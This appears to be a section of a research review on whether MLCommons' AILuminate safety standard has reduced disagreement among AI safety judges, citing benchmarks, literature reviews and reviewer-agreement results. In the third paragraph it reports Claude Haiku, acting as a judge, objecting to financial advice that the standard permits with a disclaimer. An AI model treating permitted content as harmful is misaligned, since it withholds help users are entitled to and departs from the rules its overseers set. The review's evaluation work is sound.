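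### Whether shared standards have reduced the disagreement

AILuminate, the MLCommons safety benchmark, is the most prominent attempt at a common definition of harm. It has 12 hazard categories, written rules for judging responses, and more than 24,000 test prompts for each supported language. Companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic helped develop the categories.

*SalamahBench* (2026), an Arabic safety benchmark that uses the MLCommons categories, notes that some new safeguards and datasets use them too, but that several organisations keep their own definitions. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, reviewed 373 studies and found no single protocol that covers several aspects of safety and that evaluators apply consistently to the leading models.

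Nobody seems to have measured disagreement before and after the standard appeared. There is some indirect evidence that definitions of harm share a common core. Alloula and colleagues found that removing their ordinary safety definition changed judges' accuracy by only about two points, and they note that leading developers' policies have much in common. The MLCommons categories may have contributed to this overlap, but so could similar training data and widely shared ideas of harm.

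Judges can agree on a list of harm categories and still disagree about which responses are harmful. AILuminate, for example, covers financial advice under "specialized advice" and allows a full answer if the response includes a disclaimer. Claude Haiku objected to such advice in the six-judge comparison, which conflicts with that rule. The judges there answered general questions about safety and didn't have to apply AILuminate's rules, so the result doesn't show that the standard fails. It does show that a judge needs the rule for each category as well as the list, and has to follow it.

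Work on a standard can also uncover its weaknesses. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) reports that the developers of version 0.5 of MLCommons' benchmark listed problems that could give people a false sense of safety. More than 100 researchers and engineers found many more such problems while working on the next version.

The best evidence for the MLCommons standard is the nine reviewers' high agreement on verdicts, but they rated only 40 responses, and no comparison group rated responses without the rules. The automated judge applying the same standard made many errors on the human-labelled responses, so it is not yet as reliable as the reviewers.
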